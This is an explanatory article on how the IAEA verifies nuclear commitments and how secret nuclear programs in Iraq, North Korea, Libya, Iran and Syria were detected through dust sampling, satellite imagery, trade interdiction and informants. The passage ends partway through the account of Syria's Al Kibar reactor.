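# Secret Nuclear Programs and How Their Undeclared Facilities Were Detected

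## What nuclear inspectors check, and why states hid facilities from them

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised by treaty not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body founded in 1957, checks compliance by tracking each country's uranium and plutonium, since a nuclear explosive requires one or the other. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria all made the promise, but hid nuclear work they were required to report. Inspectors and intelligence agencies discovered this work through particles in dust samples, satellite photographs, shipments of machine parts and informants.

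All five states also had legal, inspected nuclear sites. Their reasons for building secret ones, instead of quietly taking material from the inspected sites, depended on what the inspectors were checking.

### The treaty bargain

The promise comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states concluded in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, but they undertake not to hand them to anybody (Article I) and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament (Article VI). The other members give up nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept inspection of their nuclear material (Article III). In return, they get an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and a promise of "the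 fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how (Article IV).

Under Article X, any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This leaves a gap, because Article IV lets a country lawfully build much of what a weapons program needs, under inspection, before it gives notice.

### What the inspectors count

Each Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a common model from 1972. "Safeguards" is the collective term for accounting, measurement and inspection. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the procedure. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every facility that will hold any. Inspectors check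 that each facility matches its design. The operator then records what enters and leaves each area of the plant and how much should be there. Periodically, the operator takes a full physical inventory and the inspectors verify it. Any difference between the records and the inventory is listed as "material unaccounted for".

Much of the inspectors' work is simple. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), they count items, measure them with a tape and tip cans to test their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. If material stays in place between visits, they seal the container or leave a camera running, so they only need to check the seal or the footage on the next visit.

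The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium in which that isotope makes up at least 20%). Critics think the figures are too high, by a factor of two to eight according to Baker, and a worked example in the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) assumes only 4 kilograms of plutonium per weapon. The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a loss on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium would take days or weeks, so inspectors aim to detect a loss within a month. They allow three months for plutonium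 still in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they sample. For the most sensitive declared material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the state has emptied ten. Inspectors who pick 20 at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one empty container. If the state instead takes a little from all 100, inspectors can detect the loss in any container, but only if their measurements are precise enough to show a small shortfall. Inspectors therefore make rough checks on many containers and precise ones on a few.

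The 90% is a goal, and it covers only the accounting. An IAEA booklet with figures up to 1982 conceded that nobody had a method for working out how much the cameras and seals add. It also put measurement error at around 1% of the material measured. That error is harmless at a small site, but at a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year it amounts to 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb. Carlson and colleagues accept that in the largest reprocessing plants accounting alone cannot reveal the loss of one significant quantity over a year. NPPP (2014), a working paper from a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, doubts that the IAEA can meet its goal even at the fairly small number of fuel-cycle plants that already exist. In 2000, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, inspectors met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held material directly usable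 in weapons.

Still, a government planning to divert material from its declared stocks would face regular visits, random checks and a good chance of exposure, so it would have reason to look for another way to get the material.

### Two routes to weapons material, and what each leaves visible

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and today it is usually done with gas centrifuges. The other route to bomb material uses a reactor, which turns some of the uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the rest of the fuel.

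The National Research Council estimated that a reactor able to make ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect that. A state might conceivably hide the reprocessing plant underground, but the plant would still need used fuel from a reactor. The heat appears only once the reactor runs, however, and Syria had nearly finished one when Israel bombed it in 2007, so the Council's view that hiding plutonium production is "practically impossible" is a little too strong.

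Enrichment plants used to be conspicuous too, because the older gaseous diffusion plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant with the same yearly output of ten significant quantities would draw only about 300 kilowatts, roughly 1/800 of the heat the reactor gives off. Its floor area and power use would be similar to those of many large commercial buildings, so an analyst who saw it in satellite images would have little reason to suspect it. Radiation wouldn't reveal it from a distance either, since even unshielded weapons material is detectable only within about 100 meters.

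Purchases, stray particles and informants can still expose a centrifuge plant. Intelligence agencies watch trade in nuclear-related equipment. Enrichment and reprocessing shed tiny particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth (environmental sampling). People who work in the program may also talk. The National Research Council pointed out that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors, and that a government can never be certain nobody has revealed its program. But inspectors have to know which building to sample, so the search for a centrifuge plant usually has to start with a purchase or an informant.

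### Why a secret site looked like the safer bet

Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors were not really searching for hidden facilities. According to an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s, inspectors had no right to look around a country for unreported facilities, and the agency had no power to run intelligence operations. Its planners allowed for secret sites, but mainly ones that would exchange nuclear material with declared sites and so leave a discrepancy in the accounting records. They knew that a state might run a wholly separate program, but Carlson and colleagues recount that they judged inspectors would have nothing to detect in that case, and that governments would never let foreigners roam their territory. Safeguards agreements provided for special inspections at undeclared places, but the IAEA needed to know where to go before it could ask for one. It relied on national intelligence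 services to notice any large hidden plant.

According to the booklet, safeguards should make diverting declared material so risky that a determined government would prefer to leave the treaty or build a set of uninspected facilities in breach of it. Within a few years, Iraq was building such facilities. Routine inspections missed its program, even though part of it was close to inspected research sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

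### Breakout, sneak-out and Acton's argument

Analysts call it a *breakout* when a state uses its declared facilities and material to get a weapon fast, accepting that others will notice and betting that it can finish before they act. They call it a *sneak-out* when the state builds secret facilities and hopes that nobody notices. A state can also slowly take material from its declared stocks in amounts too small to be detected, which the IAEA calls *protracted diversion*.

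In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), James Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that American policy was wrongly focused on breakout. He was writing during talks that had stalled over how many centrifuges Iran could keep. Iran had installed about 19,000, and the other side wanted no more than a few thousand running. Such a cap would lengthen the time Iran needed for a breakout, but Acton thought it was being given too much weight.

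1. The IAEA had found six states in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria.
2. Every one of them had secretly done nuclear work that it was legally obliged to report.
3. None had made a "brazen attempt" to divert declared material from under the inspectors' eyes.
4. This was rational. Inspectors would probably catch even a small theft from a declared plant, while a secret enrichment plant is much harder to find.
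5. Iran had already tried it twice, first at Natanz and then inside a mountain near Qom, so a third attempt was the thing to plan for.
6. Negotiators should therefore give some ground on centrifuge numbers and ask for more help in finding secret sites.

The help Acton had in mind included the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access. It also included permission to take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place, monitoring of the non-nuclear materials that go into centrifuge feedstock, and interviews with scientists without government minders present. Acton guessed that Iran's negotiators could concede more on transparency than on centrifuges. The 2015 deal capped centrifuges and added transparency duties, including a duty to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases.

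The six cases are few and varied. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, lists eight reported breaches, adding South Korea and Egypt. The IAEA's governing board formally found non-compliance and asked the Security Council to act in only four of the eight: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Romania's breach hardly counts as a sneak-out, since it was a laboratory-scale reprocessing experiment in 1985 that a new government reported voluntarily after the old one fell. South Korea and Egypt do fit the pattern, because both cases involved unreported experiments.

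The list of states that got caught also has a selection problem, because it cannot include one that skimmed plutonium from a large plant undetected. No evidence points to such a case, but doubts about accounting at such plants mean that nobody can quite rule it out, so the list supports step 3 less strongly than it first appears to. It would also be a mistake to read the record in step 4 as a reason to watch inspected material less closely. If states avoid that material because inspectors watch it closely, the record is partly the inspectors' own achievement. Acton did not propose watching it less closely, but some readers might.

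### Two cases that fit badly

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel, but the war of early 1991 stopped the work before it succeeded. This was an attempt to divert declared material, and it is consistent with Acton's third step only because of the word "brazen", since Iraq kept the effort secret. The step is less accurate as a description of how proliferators think. Iraq had a large secret program, but turned to the material inspectors were counting when it found that program too slow for the crisis it had created.

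North Korea is the harder case. It began by hiding, and in 1992 inspectors found that its first declaration did not match their measurements. But at the end of 2002 it expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty, effective January 2003, and made plutonium at known facilities. It tested a bomb in October 2006. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center describes North Korea as the only treaty violator to have acquired nuclear weapons, which means that the one successful state on Acton's list finished the job openly. One can reply that by then no inspectors were left to defy, but this makes the claim much less interesting, because one would expect a breakout to start with sending the inspectors home.

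No state on the list began by openly seizing inspected material, but two turned to their known facilities later, Iraq when it was in a hurry and North Korea after it had been caught hiding nuclear activities. This history still supports putting extra effort into finding secret sites, where detection was weakest and where these programs started. It gives much less support to trading away limits on declared capacity, because a state whose secret program is exposed falls back on that capacity, and the more it has, the less time others have to respond. According to the Belfer Center essay, timely detection with centrifuges or separated plutonium "will always be very difficult, if not impossible."

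The National Research Council excluded open breakout, in which a state builds nuclear weapons without hiding the effort, from its 2005 study because it reasoned that this would give timely warning. But nobody stopped North Korea from testing a bomb, even though it had expelled inspectors almost four years earlier.

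## Evidence gathered by inspectors: Iraq and North Korea

IAEA inspectors first relied on environmental sampling in Iraq in 1991. Bombing had wrecked buildings at the country's main nuclear center and Iraqi staff had removed the equipment, so the inspectors had little else to examine and sampled the dust. They used the same technique in North Korea in 1992. In both countries, the results contradicted what the government had declared. Iraq had to let the inspectors stay because it had just lost a war, but North Korea could turn them away.

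### How environmental sampling works

Even good filters cannot stop a nuclear plant from releasing particles, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995). Most enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride gas, which reacts with moisture in the air when it leaks and forms tiny solid particles. Each particle has the same enrichment level as the gas that leaked. A plant's dust can therefore contain anything from depleted uranium, which has lost some of its uranium-235, to the most highly enriched uranium the plant has ever made. People and air currents carry particles into corridors and neighboring rooms, and even thorough washing leaves some behind.

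Inspectors wipe equipment and other surfaces with 10-centimeter squares of cotton cloth and seal them in bags. An IAEA laboratory near Vienna supplies the cloths, which it packs in a clean room because one stray particle could spoil the result. When the samples come back, the laboratory first measures their radiation through the bags, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). Chemists can then dissolve a whole cloth and measure the average make-up of the uranium and plutonium on it (bulk analysis), or measure single grains about a thousandth of a millimeter across (particle analysis). The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of either element, according to the IAEA.

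Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, 999 of them natural and one containing 90% uranium-235. Bulk analysis would give an average of about 0.8% uranium-235, against 0.7% in natural uranium. An analyst might notice something odd but could not tell that the plant had handled weapon-grade material. Particle analysis could show this, though it costs much more.

The mix of isotopes gives clues to the material's history. Uranium-236 forms only in reactors, so an enrichment plant with traces of it has handled uranium recovered from used fuel, and somebody has probably separated plutonium from that fuel. Uranium-234, a trace isotope, helps identify the enrichment method, because only electromagnetic and laser enrichment separate it from uranium-235. Plutonium is almost entirely man-made, so any amount beyond fallout from old bomb tests needs an explanation.

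Wipe samples are no help to inspectors who do not know which building to wipe. Particles of enriched uranium prove that somebody enriched uranium, but not necessarily near where the particles were found. In Iraq, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently carried particles from the United States to several sites, which gave false readings until the inspectors worked out the cause. Searching a whole country is harder still. Air monitoring needs many stations, running for long periods, to catch one brief release. Rivers are easier to monitor because inspectors can follow a positive result upstream, and the IAEA took samples at 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. But a small plant can hold back most of its liquid waste, and dry regions may not get enough rain to wash particles into the rivers. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, well-filtered enrichment plant,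 making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, "could be quite difficult to detect."

### Tuwaitha, and how many sites Iraq had

Before the war, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year and visited only the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams after the war. Iraq was using other buildings at Tuwaitha for undeclared enrichment work, and its scientists had secretly produced about six grams of plutonium. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes some of this work as "virtually next door" to an inspected reactor. Inspectors had no routine access to the neighboring buildings.

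The IAEA later concluded that swipes would easily have exposed this work if inspectors had taken them routinely in the 1980s. That is probably true of the program as Iraq built it, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a government expecting swipes might have put its secret work elsewhere. Moving the work would have cost more and might have made it easier to detect by other means.

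Tuwaitha was only one part of the program. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the American target list included two nuclear-related sites on January 16, 1991, just before the air war began. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 and described 16 of them as "main facilities". Thorne's lists from January 1992 name 19.

These figures are easy to confuse with those in American damage assessments, which counted 21 sites, 16 of them destroyed. That total covered every nuclear, biological and chemical site that war planners had identified, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, but the planners had not found all the sites.

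The number of sites also rose from two to about 20 partly because of what people counted. Thorne's 19 include a phosphate works that yielded uranium, factories for machine parts and test grounds for explosives, so Iraq did not have 20 plants for making bomb material. Still, the planners missed some important sites. They did not attack Al Furat, where Iraq meant to manufacture centrifuges, because they took it for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

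### How inspectors exposed the electromagnetic program

Iraq's most developed enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. The United States soon abandoned the method because it was expensive and inefficient.

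According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, electromagnetic isotope separation suited Iraq because published literature described it well and its large, static parts were easier for inexperienced engineers to build than fast-spinning centrifuges. The main equipment was also absent from international export control lists, so anyone watching for suspicious nuclear purchases had little evidence to work with.

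The inspectors who uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program had powers far beyond an ordinary safeguards agreement. On April 3, 1991, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and everything connected with it. The resolution let the IAEA inspect suspected sites as well as known ones, and destroy or remove what it found. In its first declaration, two weeks after the resolution, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material.

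The first team arrived in mid-May. At Tuwaitha it found signs that someone had further damaged some buildings after the bombing and scattered debris to hide traces of earlier work. It also visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

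As soon as the inspection team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. Thorne writes that information about an electromagnetic enrichment program "surfaced" at the same time, but does not name its source. Veterans of the Manhattan Project then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for the program's isotope separators.

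The second team spent late June trying to find the equipment. Guards at a military camp kept the team out for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time the inspectors got in. Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp, where guards again refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove through village markets to intercept it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it only partly covered.

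Meanwhile, laboratories were finding uranium in the samples that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some of it was so depleted in uranium-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. Commercial enrichment plants usually leave about 0.3% uranium-235 in their waste, but one later sample, from the collector of a recovered separator, contained just 0.06%. Nobody believed that Iraq had overtaken Western laser research, but experts took a while to accept that anyone would choose electromagnetic separation, an old method that uses a lot of power.

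On July 7, as pressure for tougher sanctions grew, Iraq declared work on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. In September, acting on intelligence, another team searched two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents on weapon design. They included a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, in front of television cameras, because they would not give the documents back.

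The photographs and the unsourced information, rather than the dust samples, led inspectors to the program, but the samples made Iraq's denials impossible to believe. The inspectors also needed the Security Council's support, and even with it, Iraqi guards repeatedly kept them out.

How close Iraq had come to a bomb is less clear. Prewar estimates were that Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material. After the war David Kay, who had led the second team, told the US Senate that it had been 12 to 18 months away. Albright later wrote that Tarmiya would not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium until at least 1993 if it started from natural uranium. It might have done so in 1992 with low-enriched uranium, but Iraq had failed to buy any. Technical problems could have delayed it much longer, so Kay's figure looks too short.

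### The plan to use inspected fuel

Four years of these inspections failed to uncover Iraq's crash effort to turn inspected reactor fuel into a bomb. The inspectors learned of it only after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. After his defection, Iraq also gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges.

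In mid-August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel, enrich part of it further and build one weapon within six months. The stock included almost 14 kilograms of fresh uranium from Russia and a little over 12 kilograms from France, most of that lightly used in a reactor, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Together, that was roughly enough for one bomb.

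Iraq later admitted that it had planned to take the fuel after the inspection of November 1990. Since inspectors came twice a year, the scientists would have had about six months before anyone counted the fuel again. Inspectors would eventually have discovered the loss, but perhaps not before Iraq had a bomb. The work was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright reports that Iraq was unlikely to have finished even a crude device before that summer or the end of the year, and a missile warhead would have taken significantly longer.

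In May 1991 the first inspection team quickly located most of the previously inspected fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland to protect it from the bombing. The inspectors could not tell from the fuel's location what Iraq had meant to do with it.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, a small amount in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because a laboratory can work out when a plutonium sample was last purified.

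Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is about

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This leaves out the decay of the americium, which is far slower. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three, regardless of the initial amount of plutonium.

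Suppose the particles from one building fall into three groups, with ratios of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16. Someone must have purified plutonium on at least three occasions, one, two and three years earlier. If the operator declared only one separation, the declaration is false.

Dating plutonium by its ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 requires single particles or unmixed samples. A blend of one-year-old and three-year-old material, with equal amounts of plutonium-241 from each, has a ratio of about 0.10 and looks like a single batch two years old. If the original separation leaves some americium in the plutonium, the plutonium looks older than it is. The ages show when plutonium was separated, but not how much.

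In North Korea, the ages of the plutonium samples indicated that plutonium had been separated several times, in different years. From the samples and other information from the inspections, the IAEA concluded that the declared plutonium did not match the reprocessing that had taken place. The IAEA gave North Korea several chances to explain in the autumn of 1992 but got no satisfactory answer.

### A refused inspection and a bomb

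The inspectors now knew that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, which could have helped them estimate the amount. American satellite images showed two suspected waste sites near the reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, and the IAEA asked for a special inspection. In February 1993 its governing board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

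In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting the IAEA carry out its standard checks. Those checks could have helped show whether the operators had already removed an earlier load of fuel and taken plutonium from it. According to UNIDIR, the IAEA's board concluded that inspectors could no longer verify the reactor's history.

The United States and North Korea reached a deal that October called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring, and the United States agreed to arrange for new power reactors. North Korea did not have to settle the questions about its past, including how much plutonium it already had, until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete.

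The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed after October 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment program. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had sold North Korea centrifuge technology. After the confrontation, North Korea expelled the inspectors.

Inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false about fourteen years before its 2006 bomb test, so a lack of warning cannot explain the failure to stop the program. The IAEA cannot physically prevent a state from making a bomb, and its main recourse is to report the violation to its members and the Security Council. The Council had already demanded that Iraq disarm after a military defeat, but other governments had to bargain with North Korea for access, and they settled for less than the inspectors needed.

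IAEA staff returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of the Yongbyon reactor and related facilities, but they had no authority to verify nuclear material. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, which confirmed that it had an enrichment program.

With no inspectors in North Korea, the agency has had to rely on satellite images and published information. By 2010 American intelligence had identified a building at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, as a second enrichment plant, but some European agencies reportedly had doubts. In 2020 Heinonen, the former safeguards chief, argued that it looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. Early images suggested that the building had several floors, with concrete on the second, as in an industrial workshop, and Heinonen saw no separate building for decontaminating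 failed centrifuges. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited North Korea's nuclear sites, was also not convinced that Kangson was an enrichment plant.

A few swipe samples from inside the Kangson building might have settled whether it was an enrichment plant. Even without them, the IAEA's director general was calling it one by June 2025, and he reported that North Korea was constructing a similar building at Yongbyon.

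## Evidence from informants, purchases and imagery: the Khan network, Iran and Syria

Analysts disagreed about Kangson for years because they had seen it only from above. In Libya, Iran and Syria, intelligence agencies had more evidence, including shipping records, a source inside a factory and photographs taken indoors. They learned of each project before the IAEA did but often waited months or years to act.

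### The Khan network and Libya

In the 1970s, A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm in the enrichment industry and took centrifuge know-how home to Pakistan. Pakistan could not make all the parts itself, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes how he later used the same network to sell the technology. Iran and North Korea were early customers, and Libya followed.

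Investigators quoted by The Washington Times (2004) described how a sale worked. Khan's partner in Dubai was a businessman named Tahir, who had won a contract in 1985 to supply air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. In about 1995 Khan asked Tahir to send two containers of centrifuge parts to Iran on an Iranian merchant ship. Iran paid about $3 million in cash, which couriers brought in suitcases to a guesthouse Khan used in Dubai. Libyan intelligence agents reportedly made contact in 1997.

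Customs officers had little chance of noticing this trade. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the network used false papers about who would use controlled parts to send them to places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, and then secretly shipped them on. It also sold ordinary equipment for oil drilling and water treatment, which made the rest of the business look normal.

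American intelligence had many hints about Khan during the 1980s and 1990s but did not get inside his network, even partly, until about 2000. British officials were also worried about Khan's sales by 2002. The CIA penetrated a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts, which led it to a shipment for Libya. In October 2003 the German-owned ship carrying the parts, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port at the request of Western governments, and officials there removed thousands of centrifuge components.

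That December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. A speaker at the Carnegie Council (2006) recalled that most people had not known Libya had one. Libya had been dealing with Khan for about six years. It had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, so the seizure did not start its change of course, but the seizure probably made it harder for Libya to leave the centrifuges out of the deal.

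About three years passed between the first penetration of the network and the seizure, partly because a raid on one supplier would have warned the others and deprived the agencies of their source. The agencies also wanted to identify all the customers. This concern was reasonable, because even after Libya's disclosures the Wilson Center still considered the identity of all the customers a major unresolved question.

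Pakistan was the other difficulty, because Khan was a national hero there and nobody but the Pakistani government could easily stop him. CIA director George Tenet confronted President Pervez Musharraf with the evidence in a New York hotel room a few months before Libya's announcement. In February 2004 Khan admitted on television that he had secretly helped North Korea, Libya and Iran over two decades. Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterward, Yourish and D'Souza reported in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

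These reasons may justify the wait after 2000. They explain much less about the years before, when the agencies had leads but apparently no informant inside the network, and when Iran received its two containers.

Purchases can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA argued that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for a type of centrifuge named after the engineer Gernot Zippe. An analyst interviewed in FDD's *The Iran Breakdown* (2025) had put the idea to Zippe, who called it "ridiculous". Iraq was buying the tubes for artillery rockets.

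### Who found Natanz?

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference that Iran was building secret nuclear sites near Natanz and at Arak. The group has had much of the credit for exposing Natanz ever since. Lewis (2007), an arms control scholar who founded the blog Arms Control Wonk, thinks it deserves less, and relies mainly on what the journalist Mark Hibbs reported in December 2002:

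- American intelligence had suspected for about a year, from satellite images and purchasing data, that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz.
- In mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference, the United States briefed the IAEA and gave it exact coordinates.

Lewis adds that the NCRI got the purpose of Natanz wrong. It described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel.

Hibbs's account presumably came from officials who had an interest in looking well informed. But Lewis is probably right that the Americans knew first. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that the NCRI knew before they did, and the group's mistake suggests that its informants knew where the site was but not what it was for. Still, the NCRI made the sites public, which neither Washington nor the IAEA had done, and Iran then had to answer questions about them in the open.

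Private analysts could now buy and examine satellite images themselves. The analyst in the FDD interview recalled that they quickly found the site near Arak, a plant for making heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Natanz was harder to interpret. In December 2002, Corey Hinderstein, then at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, was the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with over 100 centrifuges installed, as well as much larger underground halls under construction.

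Natanz was not clearly a violation, because the rule that then applied to Iran did not require a state to give the IAEA a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken its obligations elsewhere, and inspectors established the most important breach at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran.

Iran admitted that it had made centrifuge parts at Kalaye but denied having tested any centrifuge with uranium. It refused to let inspectors take swipe samples there until August 2003, after workers had considerably renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. It also said its centrifuge program dated from 1985, which meant it had stayed out of public view for about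 17 years.

The highly enriched particles at first suggested that Iran had made near-weapon-grade material. Iran said they came from contaminated second-hand parts it had imported. Pakistan later supplied parts for comparison, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The swipes showed that Iran had lied about testing, but alone they would have made its program look more advanced than it was.

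### Fordow and the date of a decision

Iran's second enrichment plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time when Iran wrote to the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of hiding it. Iran's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* replied that Iran had already notified the IAEA. That is true, but the letter came so late that Western officials suspected Iran had found out the accusation was coming.

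Inspectors visited Fordow in late October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009) reports that Iran was building the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges but had not yet installed any. Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the plant. If that was true, swipe samples could not have exposed Fordow before the announcement. The layout matched detailed design information that several governments had given the IAEA, so at least one of them probably had a source with access to the plans.

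Iran and the IAEA disagreed about when Iran should have reported the plant. The 180-day rule came from an older version of a provision called Code 3.1. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying that version in March 2007 and argued that the 180-day rule was back in force. Under that rule the letter was early, because Iran did not plan to start the plant until 2011. The IAEA's legal adviser answered that a state cannot change or suspend such an arrangement by itself (IAEA, 2009).

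Iran said that its atomic energy organization received the site and construction of the plant began in the second half of 2007. Even by those dates, Iran was about two years late under the stricter rule. But several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted that rule. If they were right, Iran broke its obligations even on its own reading of the law.

Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but they did not reveal the purpose of the construction, because a tunnel for centrifuges looks much like any other tunnel. Iran said it had prepared several such sites as emergency shelters for various organizations and had later assigned this one to enrichment in case Natanz was bombed. The IAEA therefore asked for the original drawings and interviews with the project manager and designers.

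Iran's fear of bombing was reasonable, and the United States did bomb Fordow in June 2025. That fear explains why Iran would bury a plant, and perhaps why it would want to hide one, but safeguards agreements make no exception for it. The late notice also left the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

### The building at Al Kibar

American analysts had clues about Syria's reactor for about six years before they could identify it. Officials described the sequence to reporters in the April 2008 *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*. In 2001 the analysts obtained information about contacts between North Korean nuclear personnel and senior Syrians. After rereading older reports, they concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was. In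 2005 new information pointed to the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria.

Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. Its exterior was already complete. Syria had put thin walls and a light roof around the reactor hall to hide its outline, which resembled that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. The building stood in a canyon, with no power lines and no obvious ventilation or cooling system. One official conceded that it was hard to tell the building's purpose from the outside.

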